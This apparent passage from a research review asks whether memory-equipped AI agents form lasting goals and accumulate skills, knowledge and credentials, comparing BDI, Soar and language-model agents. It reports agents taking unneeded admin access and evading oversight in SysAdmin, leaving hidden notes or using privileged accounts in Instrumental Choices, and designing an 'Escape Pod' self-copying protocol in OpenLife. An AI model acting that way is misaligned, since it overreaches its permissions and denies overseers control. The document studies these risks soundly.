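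The argument therefore assumes a lasting goal and can't establish one. Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist largely of bounded services, could accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

It is also a mistake to infer a lasting goal from a full memory store. Voyager's harness stored programs automatically, and the agent gave up nothing to save them, so the library would have grown in the same way if the model had had no goal beyond the current task.

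### Skills, knowledge and credentials

The things an agent stores differ in what they make possible. Credentials here include logins, access keys and any other standing permission to act.

| Stored item | The choir's agent | What it makes possible | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A script for correcting postcodes | Faster action | When the work changes |
| Knowledge | A note that the old file is unreliable | Better choices | When the facts change |
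| Credential | A login to the choir's mailbox | Actions the agent couldn't otherwise take | When it expires or someone revokes it |

If the agent loses the script, it can write another, and if it loses the note, it can find out again that the file is unreliable. But if it loses the login, it can't send a message from the choir's address unless it breaks in or persuades someone to help. An agent that keeps the login can write to all 120 members long after the address check is over, and might do so because it misread a request or believed a false note. Its aims could be the same as last month, but a mistake would now have larger consequences.

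*AuthorityLens* (2026) measures a similar effect in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can bring about essentially the same outcomes whether or not its settings require approval for some actions, but in the approval-based modes it can bring about only 53% of them without approval, compared with 100% in Full Access mode. Switching to Full Access removes the need for approval without giving the model a new goal.

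The categories overlap, since a note can contain a password and a skill can include a login. Credentials can also give an agent other kinds of power. Software agents can hire and pay people on RentAHuman, an online marketplace. Zhu and Cai cite an analysis of 303 jobs posted there, 99 of which came through channels built for software. Some of the 303 involved impersonating someone or getting past an identity check. It isn't possible to tell from the channel whether an agent or its owner thought of a job, but an agent with an account and a budget can evidently get access that its own software lacks.

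Zhu and Cai recommend that standing permissions have renewal conditions, spending limits and a way to revoke them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) goes further by recommending that an agent's permissions fit the user's current goal. Under that rule, an agent could keep its skills and notes for years without accumulating permission to act.

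### What personal assistants store, and who told them to

Personal assistants that run continuously now store skills, knowledge and credentials. The best studied is OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw saves by reading its code, running it on a virtual machine and comparing copies of the disk made after each action. One hidden folder held skills, daily notes, a profile of the user, scheduled jobs, logins for messaging services and access keys for model providers.

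Most of the prompting to save and read memory came from people or from the harness. According to Gruber and Hilgert, requests such as "remember this" lead the agent to update its daily notes, and an instruction file tells it to read the two latest ones at the start of each session. *Agents of Chaos* describes a prompt that tells the agent to save important information before the harness compresses its context. CoPaw, a variant of OpenClaw, writes to memory more proactively, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), but its designers chose this behavior too.

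Agents get skills in similar ways. An OpenClaw prompt recorded for *MacAgentBench* (2026) listed 53 skills and included seven files that OpenClaw generates when installed. Users can add more skills from an online library. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the library's second most downloaded skill lets an agent find and add other skills when it needs them. An agent with this skill may add many others on its own initiative, but only after its owner has given it this one.

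Some of OpenClaw's features look like self-protection. Omohundro predicts that advanced systems will store their data redundantly to guard against loss. OpenClaw keeps numbered backups of its settings, and when someone deletes a conversation, the program renames the file and leaves it on the disk. This is how the program normally handles its files, though an observer who saw only the disk might conclude that the agent was protecting its past.

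The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had unusually broad access. They could run any command and change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. They also got their own email accounts, but the researchers had encouraged this, and the agents needed a lot of human help with the setup.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) shows how much storage can depend on instructions. The researchers gave an OpenClaw agent access to live accounts on Gmail and the payment service Stripe, and asked it to make harmless additions to its memory, such as recording a refund policy. All four models they tested always complied. When the researchers told the agent to be cautious about changing its files and to wait for the owner's approval, compliance fell to between 0.5% and 13%. This fits an agent that takes notes because people want it to, but an agent that kept notes for its own purposes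 might have obeyed too, and the test didn't count notes that nobody had requested.

### Whether agents sought more access than they needed

None of the studies reviewed here tests whether an always-on assistant gathers skills, knowledge or access for goals beyond its tasks. The closest experiments used much shorter runs, and agents that researchers left without a task did not ask for more capability.

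*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, a Linux computer to look after. Each run consisted of ten tasks on the same machine in one continuous conversation, so the agent had a record of its earlier tasks, and it could also see the names of the tasks to come. One sample task was to restrict remote logins to people with an approved key. An agent that also added its own key to the administrator's account could get back in later, and the convergence argument predicts that an agent would want this kind of credential.

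Such behaviour was rare. Across 2,800 tasks, a judging model flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, meaning that an agent acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what the task required. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of them, or 1.4% of tasks. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the Gemini cases were probably mistakes, because it often started the next task on the list before anyone had assigned it.

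The figures may understate how often agents took extra access. Azarm and colleagues tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator rights where using them is standard practice. They also saw models loosen login rules and set administrator passwords. Power-seeking was more common on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns (8.7%) than on those that took five or fewer (1.0%), plausibly because agents sought more power when they were stuck, to finish their current task. The researchers suggest running future tests over days or weeks, because an advantage from controlling the machine might take that long to build up.

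In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, an agent answering support tickets could leave hidden notes for future sessions instead of using the approved handover queue. In another, it could submit a job through a more privileged account than the one assigned to it. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), but 73 of those runs were in three other tasks. Agents therefore left hidden notes or used the privileged account in at most 13 of the 480 runs where they could.

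The researchers also varied whether the shortcut was useful. When they allowed it, agents took it in about 8% of runs where it helped and less than 1% of runs where it didn't. This supports part of the convergence argument, since the agents seem to have responded to usefulness and not only to permission. But the shortcut was useful only for the task at hand. The researchers didn't vary its value for later goals, and they list the lack of long-running memory among the study's limitations.

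### What would show instrumental accumulation

An agent would give good evidence that it is accumulating resources for a later goal if it gathered more than its present tasks require, gave up something now to do so, and gathered differently when its expected future changed.

Suppose the choir's agent needs the mailbox for one afternoon but asks for a year's access. The agent may simply have been careless. The request would be stronger evidence that the agent was preparing for later if applying for the longer permission left it less time to check addresses, because it would then be sacrificing progress on its current task. The secretary could also tell some copies of the agent that they will keep their memory and logins, and tell others that they will lose both tonight. An agent that was preparing for later should apply for the longer permission only if it expects to keep the access.

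Other explanations predict different results:

| Why the agent gathers | More than present tasks need? | Costs something now? | Changes with the expected future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness saves every success | Often | No | No |
| Training gave the model a habit of thorough note-taking | Often | Usually | Probably not |
| The model overestimates what the task needs | Yes | Usually | No |
| The agent is preparing for a later goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

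An agent that met all three criteria might still be serving someone else's goal. If its standing instruction is to be ready for whatever the secretary asks next month, it should also stop preparing when it learns that the secretary won't ask for anything then.

One result from SysAdmin partly fits the criteria. When the prompt included a warning that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair tasks it had already failed much more often than it did without the warning. This took extra turns and depended on what the agent expected to happen to it. But passing more tests gave it no new skill or access, and both the threat and the target came from the prompt. Across all seven models, the threat alone did not increase power-seeking. The rate before correction was 1.0% with the threat and 2.0% without it.

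## Goals stored as explicit structures: BDI agents and Soar

In most language-model agents, a goal is a sentence in a prompt or a memory file, and the harness stores it the same way it stores facts. Earlier AI researchers gave goals their own data structures and wrote rules for when a program should keep or drop a goal. Two of the best-known designs are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents and Soar. Both separate storing a goal from being committed to it, and a text memory alone provides only the storage.

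Suppose a program drives a delivery van and has to take a box of books to a school. At 10:40 it finds a fallen tree across Bridge Road, the only way in. A crew will clear the road by two o'clock, and the van is carrying other parcels. If the program has a lasting goal, it should deliver the other parcels, go back to the school after two, and stop trying once it has delivered the books.

### Intentions as a limit on deliberation

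A BDI agent has three main components. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the outcomes it should bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has chosen. Despite the psychological names, a belief can be as simple as a variable or a database entry.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. He described an intention as a partial plan that someone is committed to carrying out. For example, a driver who has decided to take books to a school can think about smaller questions, such as where to park, without reconsidering at every junction whether to go.

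Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give an engineering argument for storing a program's choice of action as an intention and reconsidering it only when something significant happens. This is a compromise between two alternatives. If the program recalculated its best action after every change in the world, the world might change again before it finished. If it instead carried out its first choice to the end, as ordinary software does, it might continue after the choice had stopped making sense.

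Their main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport that ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once. One agent worked out the landing order and gave each aircraft an arrival time. It kept to this schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in order, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but the aircraft could still meet their times, the agent did not recalculate, although classical decision theory would require it to. OASIS was thus designed so that keeping a goal improves performance by saving computation, which is one reason to expect that goal persistence and competence will be hard to separate in other systems.

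### When an agent may drop a goal

The standard definition of a persistent goal comes from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), who analysed intention by specifying when an agent can give up its goals. An agent has p as a persistent goal if:

1. it has the goal that p will become true later, and believes that p is not true now; and
2. before it drops this goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

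In symbols, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(later p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(p) ∨ BEL(never p), ¬GOAL(later p)]

BEL(p) means that the agent believes p, and BEFORE[x, y] means that x must happen before y. If p is "the books are at the school", the van's program cannot drop the goal just because the fallen tree has closed the road, since it believes the road will reopen.

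A weaker version of the definition attaches a reason, q, to the goal and adds a third ground for dropping it, which is that the agent believes q is false, or BEL(¬q). If q is "the school wants the books", an agent that learns the school has cancelled can drop the goal. Rao and Georgeff call an agent with the stronger kind of goal "fanatically committed" and describe the weaker kind of commitment as relativized.

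A goal can meet the definition however long it lasts and whether a user supplied it or the agent chose it. Some behaviour that looks persistent doesn't qualify, such as Voyager's pursuit of its tasks, because the harness dropped them after a fixed number of failures. An agent can also satisfy the definition and still stop far too early. The agent in Project Sid that imagined a bagel and then stopped looking for food had a false belief that entitled it to stop.

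Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as separate from goals and define three strategies for keeping them. They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the different ways events could go. Something is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one, and ◇p means that p eventually becomes true. If I stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇p), all three strategies have the same form:

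I → inevitable (I U stop)

In words, an agent that has the intention will keep it until (U) the stopping condition holds. Only that condition differs.

| Commitment | Stopping condition | In words | If a flood cuts the school off for good | If the school cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(p) | The agent believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) | Or it no longer believes that success is possible | Stops | Keeps trying |
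| Open-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) | Or it no longer has this as a goal | Stops | Stops |

The last column assumes that a cancellation removes the goal but leaves the delivery physically possible. Agents can also mix strategies. An agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means would give up the delivery if the school cancelled, but it would not look for a better route once it had chosen one.

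Most users probably want an open-minded agent, but it is the hardest kind to recognise from outside. If the van turns round halfway to the school, an observer who doesn't know what information the agent had received can't tell whether it lost its goal or learned of a cancellation.

Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intends. Such an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, and they add a rule that an agent eventually gives up every intention, which prevents endless procrastination. As they point out, the conclusion follows whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, and they call such an agent "competent". So even in this logic, a lasting goal guarantees success only if the agent is also good at judging the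 state of the world.

### How a BDI program runs

In the 1995 version, the program repeats one loop:

1. It reads a queue of new events and lists the options they open up.
2. It selects some of these options and adds them to its intentions.
3. If an intention calls for an action now, it carries out the action.
4. It collects any events that happened in the meantime.
5. It drops the desires and intentions it has fulfilled.
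6. It drops the ones it can no longer fulfil.

The last two steps apply the commitment strategy on every cycle. An agent with a text memory usually has no equivalent steps, so a finished task stays in its notes until the model or a person removes it.

Rao and Georgeff explain that this ideal loop would need logical proofs that no computer could complete. Working systems therefore rely on a library of plans that programmers write in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions and subgoals. When the agent adopts a plan, the program puts that plan on a stack and puts the plans for its subgoals above it. An agent can have several stacks, and it can suspend one until some condition is met.

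### Soar: subgoals that come from impasses

Soar is a general architecture for AI agents that researchers have been developing since the early 1980s. It stores skills as if-then rules. These rules respond to the contents of working memory, which describes the agent's current situation. Some rules propose actions, called operators, and others add preferences among them. A fixed procedure then selects one operator.

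Sometimes the preferences don't settle the choice, or no rule can carry out the selected operator. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, call this an impasse, and the architecture creates a subgoal to resolve it. One of their examples is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board. If three moves are possible and no rule favours one of them, the agent gets the subgoal of choosing between them, and it can work out where each would lead. If it reaches another impasse while doing this, the architecture creates a further subgoal below the first, so the subgoals form a stack.

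A subgoal disappears as soon as its impasse does. If two moves are tied and the agent finds that the first is bad, Soar immediately selects the second and abandons the rest of the comparison. It also deletes everything in working memory that served only the subgoal. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes an agent that can't decide which of several blocks to move. If a person takes away all the blocks but one, the subgoal vanishes although the agent has achieved nothing. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals end with a belief about success or failure, whereas Soar's subgoals end when the agent no longer needs them. Laird and colleagues write that the architecture defines when a goal ends, not whether it succeeded or failed.

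They also write that all goals in Soar arise from impasses. The architecture does create subgoals this way, but in the tile puzzle the programmer supplies the top-level goal by describing the final arrangement.

Soar learns by saving the results of subgoals as new rules, a process called chunking. When a similar situation comes up later, the new rule supplies the answer, so Soar doesn't reach an impasse or create a subgoal. A practised agent therefore creates fewer explicit goals than a beginner on the same task. Measuring goal-directedness by counting the goals in working memory would make the agent seem to lose its goals as it became more skilled.

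A restart has the opposite effect. According to Soar's command reference, reinitialising an agent clears its working memory and goal stack but keeps its learned rules. The agent still has its skills but no record in working memory of what it was using them for, much as AutoGPT could use Voyager's skill library without adopting Voyager's goal. For a goal to survive, the agent needs a copy elsewhere. Laird lists long-term goals among the contents of semantic memory, a separate store of facts that the agent searches by partly describing the item it is looking for.

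### The blocked road in three agents

In the BDI van, the school delivery is a stack with "deliver the books" at the bottom and "drive along Bridge Road" above it. The program receives the fallen tree as an event. No plan for a detour applies, so the program suspends the stack until the road is open and works on the stack for the next parcel. When a report arrives that the road has reopened, the program resumes the first stack. It never has to search for the goal, but its behaviour depends on what the programmers foresaw, and the van won't wait if they wrote no plan for waiting. If a single-minded agent wrongly concludes that the school is permanently out of reach, it drops the intention and restores it after the road reopens only if some plan responds to that event.

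In the Soar van, the agent has selected an operator for delivering the books to the school. The road is blocked, so no rule proposes a next step, and the resulting impasse creates a subgoal of finding another route. There isn't one, so the agent selects the next parcel instead. This changes a decision higher up the stack, and the architecture removes the subgoals for the school delivery. The stack handles an obstacle within a task well, because the agent automatically returns to the task afterward, but it doesn't keep a task that the agent has set aside for another. To return to the school delivery after two o'clock, the agent must have recorded it outside the stack, and something must prompt the agent to check that record.

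The third van runs on a language model with a notes file. The model writes that the school's books are still on board, that Bridge Road is blocked until two, and that it should try again then. When the harness returns the note in a later call, the model can respond without a ready-made plan. It might arrange for a teacher to meet the van at the tree. This flexibility about means is the main advantage of language models over the older designs.

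But nothing in the notes file makes the model keep the goal. At the next revision, it might shorten the note to "avoid Bridge Road", which keeps the fact about the road but omits the delivery. The file also doesn't separate beliefs from intentions, whereas a BDI agent does. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. In a notes file, "the van reaches the school at three" could be a forecast, a promise or an instruction, and the model has to infer which.

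| | BDI agent | Soar | Agent with a text plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is | A suspended stack of plans | Working memory while active; semantic memory if the agent saved it | A sentence in a file |
| What brings it back | An event that meets the stack's condition | A search with a suitable cue | The harness loads the file or a search returns the sentence |
| What removes it | The commitment rule | A change in the situation or a higher decision; a restart | An edit, or a summary that omits it |
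| If nothing brings it back | The stack stays suspended | The saved copy has no effect | The sentence has no effect |

The bottom row is nearly the same for all three agents, so storing a goal in a special structure doesn't remove the need for a trigger. The BDI agent has the most reliable trigger, because the program attaches a resume condition to the goal when it suspends the stack.

### Goals as ordinary memories that fade

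Some cognitive scientists deny that people have a special store for goals. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue that the goal stack began as a convenience. Early researchers wanted to study how people break a problem into parts, so they assumed that a suspended goal would be available when needed. Later researchers treated this assumption as a discovery about the mind. As evidence against it, Altmann and Trafton cite findings that people choose goals in highly individual orders when a task doesn't require them to take up the newest first, and that they systematically forget certain kinds of goals, which a stack doesn't easily explain.

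In their own model, every goal has a level of activation that fades with time, and the most active goal directs behaviour. A person has to strengthen a new goal deliberately for a moment to make it more active than the old ones. If they strengthen it too much, it can direct behaviour again later, when it is no longer wanted. A person returns to a suspended goal only with help from a cue that was present when they set the goal aside and is present again later. A human driver might remember the books when passing the sign for Bridge Road, but forget them on a day when the other deliveries were across town.

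Altmann and Trafton tested the model by simulating people's times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between pegs and often has to suspend one goal to reach another. Later evidence from Hodgetts and Jones (2006), who interrupted people solving a similar puzzle, also fits the model. The people took longer to recover a goal the longer it had been suspended, and also after a more complex interruption. A perfect stack would return the goal equally fast every time. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to intentions that people must remember to carry out later.

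Soar's developers ran into the same problem in software. Li and Laird (2013), in *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals*, simulated a robot that carried objects between rooms along a fixed route. They loaded its deliveries into semantic memory before the run. The robot could retrieve them into working memory, but Soar removed them again when their activation fell too low. Activation depends on how recently and how often the agent has used a record:

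activation = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + …)

Each t is the time since one use, and d sets the speed of forgetting. With d = 0.5, a delivery that the robot last used 100 steps ago has an activation of ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If the robot also used it 25 steps ago, the activation is ln(0.1 + 0.2), or about −1.2. With a threshold of −2, Soar would remove the delivery from working memory in the first case and keep it in the second.

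Soar deletes nothing from semantic memory, so the robot could always recover a delivery by searching for it. But to start the search, it had to recognise that a delivery was relevant, which it could do only if the delivery was already in working memory. Li and Laird call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their solution was a trigger unrelated to any particular goal. The robot went through all its unfinished deliveries at regular intervals, for example every 400 movements, or whenever it entered a room.

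This works until the list is so long that the robot forgets the first delivery before it has retrieved the last. On the curve Li and Laird fitted to their results, the limit is about 1,500 deliveries at d = 0.5 but only about 38 at d = 0.9. A robot might therefore fail to return for a parcel because it has too many other tasks, even if its record of that one is perfect.

Another Soar agent, in *Spontaneous Retrieval for Prospective Memory*, recalled its goal without deliberately searching for it. Related things in its surroundings raised the goal's activation until the architecture automatically returned the goal to working memory. The agent did better when it had stored the goal in more specific terms.

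A language-model agent that retrieves its memories by search is more like Altmann and Trafton's forgetful person than a BDI program. The retrieval score in Smallville, for example, also combined recency with a match to the current situation. If such an agent stops pursuing a goal after researchers change its surroundings, it may still have the goal but lack the cue to retrieve it. Restoring the old surroundings would help researchers tell whether the cue or the goal is missing.

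### Commitment rules in language-model agents

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language-model agents in terms taken from systems such as Soar. Working memory holds the information for the current decision, including active goals. Long-term memory is divided into experiences, facts and skills, with the skills partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. This mapping is useful for classifying memory stores, but a language-model agent can have all the same kinds of memory as Soar without having Soar's rules for when a subgoal begins and ends.

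Developers often supply the missing rule in the prompt. Project Sid's instruction to keep a subgoal until the agent achieved it is close to blind commitment. Letta's instruction to stop background runs that no longer have a purpose is closer to Cohen and Levesque's relativized goal. Anthropic's instruction to check the memory directory first works like the doorway in Li and Laird's simulation, since it makes the agent look for unfinished work even when nothing has reminded it of a goal.

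A model may not follow its prompt, so a prompt is a weaker guarantee than a program. In a more reliable hybrid, the harness would store each goal as a separate record, with its reason and stopping conditions, and the model would work out how to achieve it. The van's record could hold the delivery, the school's order and a condition for trying again, and the model could still think of the teacher at the tree.

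The weak point would be the beliefs. If the harness drops a goal whenever the model reports success, it will also drop the goal when the model has made up the success. A harness that tracks verified progress avoids some of these errors. For the van, the program could wait for the school's signature before deleting the record.

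## Agents given a memory and no task

Voyager picked its own tasks, but its developers had written an overall aim into the prompt. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no aim. They had a memory store, a prompt stating that they had no task, and a harness that kept restarting them. Every agent found something to do, and some worked on projects that no prompt had named. These are among the best candidates so far for self-directed projects, but the memory store probably did not produce them.

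### Ten cycles with nothing assigned

Szeider ran six leading models from mid-2025 three times each. Each run had ten cycles. In each cycle, the agent could reason, use its tools and write a closing note. The harness then restarted it with that note and the run's full history. One tool was a key-value memory, where the agent could save text under a name and later read, search or delete it. Another let it send messages to a human operator, who gave short replies. The agents could not run code.

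The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. An agent that did nothing for ten cycles would therefore have disobeyed the prompt.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent built something, such as a system for managing knowledge. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in seven, it theorised about its own nature.

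| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Theorised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

### From ant colonies to debugging

One o3 agent first set itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which repeats a phrase from the prompt, and then chose ant colonies as its topic. Ants mark good routes with chemicals called pheromones. Programmers imitate this in ant colony optimisation, where simulated ants strengthen the marks on better routes and unused marks evaporate.

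While considering how such algorithms fail between cycles 3 and 5, the agent proposed a negative pheromone to mark bad routes and wrote pseudocode for it. The formula divides a route's appeal by 1 + nᵞ, where n is the amount of negative pheromone and γ sets how strongly it repels. With γ = 1, for example, a route with three units of negative pheromone keeps a quarter of its appeal.

In cycles 6 and 7 the agent worked out when the algorithm would be stable in a toy case with two paths, and noted that negative pheromone could steer a learning system away from dangerous actions. It then planned an experiment to test this in a simulated grid and wrote the Python program. It couldn't run the program, so in cycle 10 it traced the code by reasoning and found four bugs, including a possible division by zero. The agent was planning to fix them when the run ended.

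The project was largely self-directed, since the agent chose the topic, built on its earlier work and found a substitute for running the code. But nothing interrupted the project and no other task competed with it, so the run doesn't show how firmly the agent held its aim. The agent also never found out whether the algorithm works.

The operator had more influence on some of the other runs. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the study was meant to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. Later it predicted that its first action in cycle 9 would be to message the operator, but it read its stored description of itself instead and treated the failed prediction as a finding. An Opus agent turned from Gödel's theorems to scientific theories of consciousness after the operator challenged its reasoning.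 Opus and Sonnet agents sent the operator about eight messages per run on average, while o3 agents sent fewer than one.

### Why training explains more than memory

All the agents had the same memory tools, but what they did without a task depended heavily on the model. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs built projects, and all three Opus runs turned to philosophy. Three of the six models therefore had all three of their runs in one pattern. If the 18 results had been distributed among the models at random, any given model would have had this happen about 9% of the time. Szeider attributes the GPT-5 and o3 results to a strong bias from training towards completing tasks and producing deliverables, which seems the most plausible explanation.

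Szeider set most of the models to produce output with little randomness, which would tend to make repeated runs alike. But Grok 4 had the lowest possible randomness setting and still produced a different pattern each time.

The experiment also gave the memory store little chance to matter. The harness supplied the full history at every cycle, so an agent that saved nothing could still have read about its project there. An agent's responses over a whole run averaged between 45,000 and 83,000 characters, depending on the model, or very roughly 11,000 to 21,000 tokens, which is well within these models' context windows. Every agent Szeider ran had both the memory store and the history. The harness also restarted every agent and had it reflect and plan for the next cycle, which provided some continuity.

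None of the agents tried to outlast its session, asked for more capability or complained about its limits. This is weak evidence against the idea that an agent with memory and free time will start trying to preserve or extend itself. However, the runs were short, the agents were told they would be restarted immediately after each response, and they had no tools for keeping themselves running.

A simpler experiment gives stronger evidence that the agents' goals come from training. In the March 2026 essay *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Changkun describes giving Claude and OpenAI's Codex a clean computer and letting each set its own goals for 42 rounds. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid turn on and off by simple rules. Codex built a to-do app. Changkun restarted the experiment several times, and each model chose the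 same theme every time. Each restart used a new machine and an empty context, so no stored note could have carried the theme over.

Within a run, each round started from the files the previous round had left on the machine, which served as a memory and gave the agent something to return to. The prompt also affected how the agent continued. With no further guidance, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation. When Changkun suggested that it spend about 80% of its effort consolidating and 20% exploring, Claude developed the simulation's mathematics in more depth.

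Models also show characteristic habits in conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics. The debates settled into stable patterns that depended on the model, not the topic. When two different models debated, each could shift the other towards its habits, and some models were much easier to influence than others. The researchers chose the topics, so this is evidence more about style than about goals.

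### Memory as a record of what is finished

Memory may matter more for helping an agent leave a project than for keeping it on one. Nachkov and colleagues found that a small agent repeated tasks when it forgot to record them, and also when it saved a task's result but not the task itself. It produced the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

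Suppose training makes a calculator an agent's favourite thing to build and a password generator its second favourite. Without a memory file, the agent builds a calculator in every run. Once the file shows that the calculator is finished, it builds a password generator instead. The file removes an option but doesn't change the agent's preferences.

The agent could also lose a user's wishes in the same way. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its choices in the next run but did not save the request, so the effect soon disappeared. These are qualitative observations of one small model, but they suggest that memory determines which of the model's likely choices are still open, and that a new aim lasts only if the agent writes it down.

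But training doesn't fully determine what an agent does. Cloos and colleagues started 13 agents from identical conditions, all running Claude Opus 4.7, in the simulated island study where editing an agent's notes removed its skill at building towers. They gave the agents a curious disposition and no goal, and replied "continue" whenever one stopped. Over 30 hours the agents specialised. One developed a preference for drawing patterns on the ground. Another acquired a false belief about placing blocks, which cut the number of towers it built to about a tenth.

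The agents had the same model and starting point, so their differences must have begun with chance events or small variations in output. Their notes could then have preserved and enlarged those differences. One agent reached the highest point on the island after an hour and spent the next hour spelling its name with 31 cubes. It later called the cubes a monument to "who I am". The tower test used an assigned task, so it doesn't show whether the notes also preserved the agents' interests.

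### What happens without a restart

Most models do much less when the harness doesn't restart them. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), the largest study of this kind, gave ten models folders of realistic records from invented public services, such as a city deciding how to spend a budget. Each run was a single episode of up to 50 turns. Under three open-ended prompts, one of which was "Do what you want.", 80.3% of runs reached the turn or time limit without the agent writing a file. Only 18.7% produced an artifact or a task that the agent had set itself.

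The choice of model again had the largest effect on the share of productive runs, which ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although most of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. In an earlier set of runs with almost nothing in the folder, 16.0% were productive, and the models ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.79). Overall, giving agents realistic work to find did not make them more likely to do any.

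Both this study and Szeider's included Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's, it examined itself in some way in all three runs, for ten cycles each. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. This suggests that Szeider's loop, with its restarts and requests for a plan, caused much of the sustained activity.

The two studies aren't fully comparable. Kozachek and Srivastava classed a run as idle if the agent wrote no file, so an agent that spent ten cycles on philosophy could have been counted as idle. Their agents also had no way to message a person, and in about a third of the open-ended runs the agent said it needed an instruction. An agent that would have asked for work therefore looked the same as one that would not have.

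### Twelve weeks of agents living for themselves

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The project extended OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, with a more elaborate memory, and a timer woke the agents at intervals. Each agent had a budget for its model calls, and running out of money counted as death.

At first the agents mostly responded to messages and started little on their own, even though they already kept diaries that they read on waking. OpenClaw's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and forbade it to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed these lines and described the agent as artificial life. They also relabelled the assistant and the user in its transcripts as "Self" and "Other".

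Spontaneous messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the run, so they can't isolate the effect of the new prompt, but they think it plausibly caused much of the increase. Having a memory was evidently not enough to make the agents take the initiative. The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes, which includes messages the agent sent because the timer had woken it.

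Some of the agents' activities lasted for weeks. One agent, sami, wrote essays and a blog, compiled a book and sold one copy for $5 on day 85. Another, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the difference between them can't come from the model alone. They may have had different instructions or encounters.

The researchers did a lot to keep these activities going. They created accounts, repaired failures and built tools, often at the agents' request. No agent earned enough to replace its initial $600, so from 9 May the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day.

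The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agreed that its host had died. Unlike any of Szeider's agents, these agents asked for more capability and planned how to outlast a failure. But presenting an agent as a living thing in its prompt and giving it a budget that can kill it comes close to assigning survival as a goal, so the contrast is better evidence about prompts and incentives than about memory.

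### The AI Village's free weeks

The longest-running public example is the AI Village, started in April 2025 by AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities. Its agents have their own computers and a shared group chat. Kozobarich writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. After every 40 actions, an agent updates a memory file, which the harness includes in that agent's later prompts. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it.

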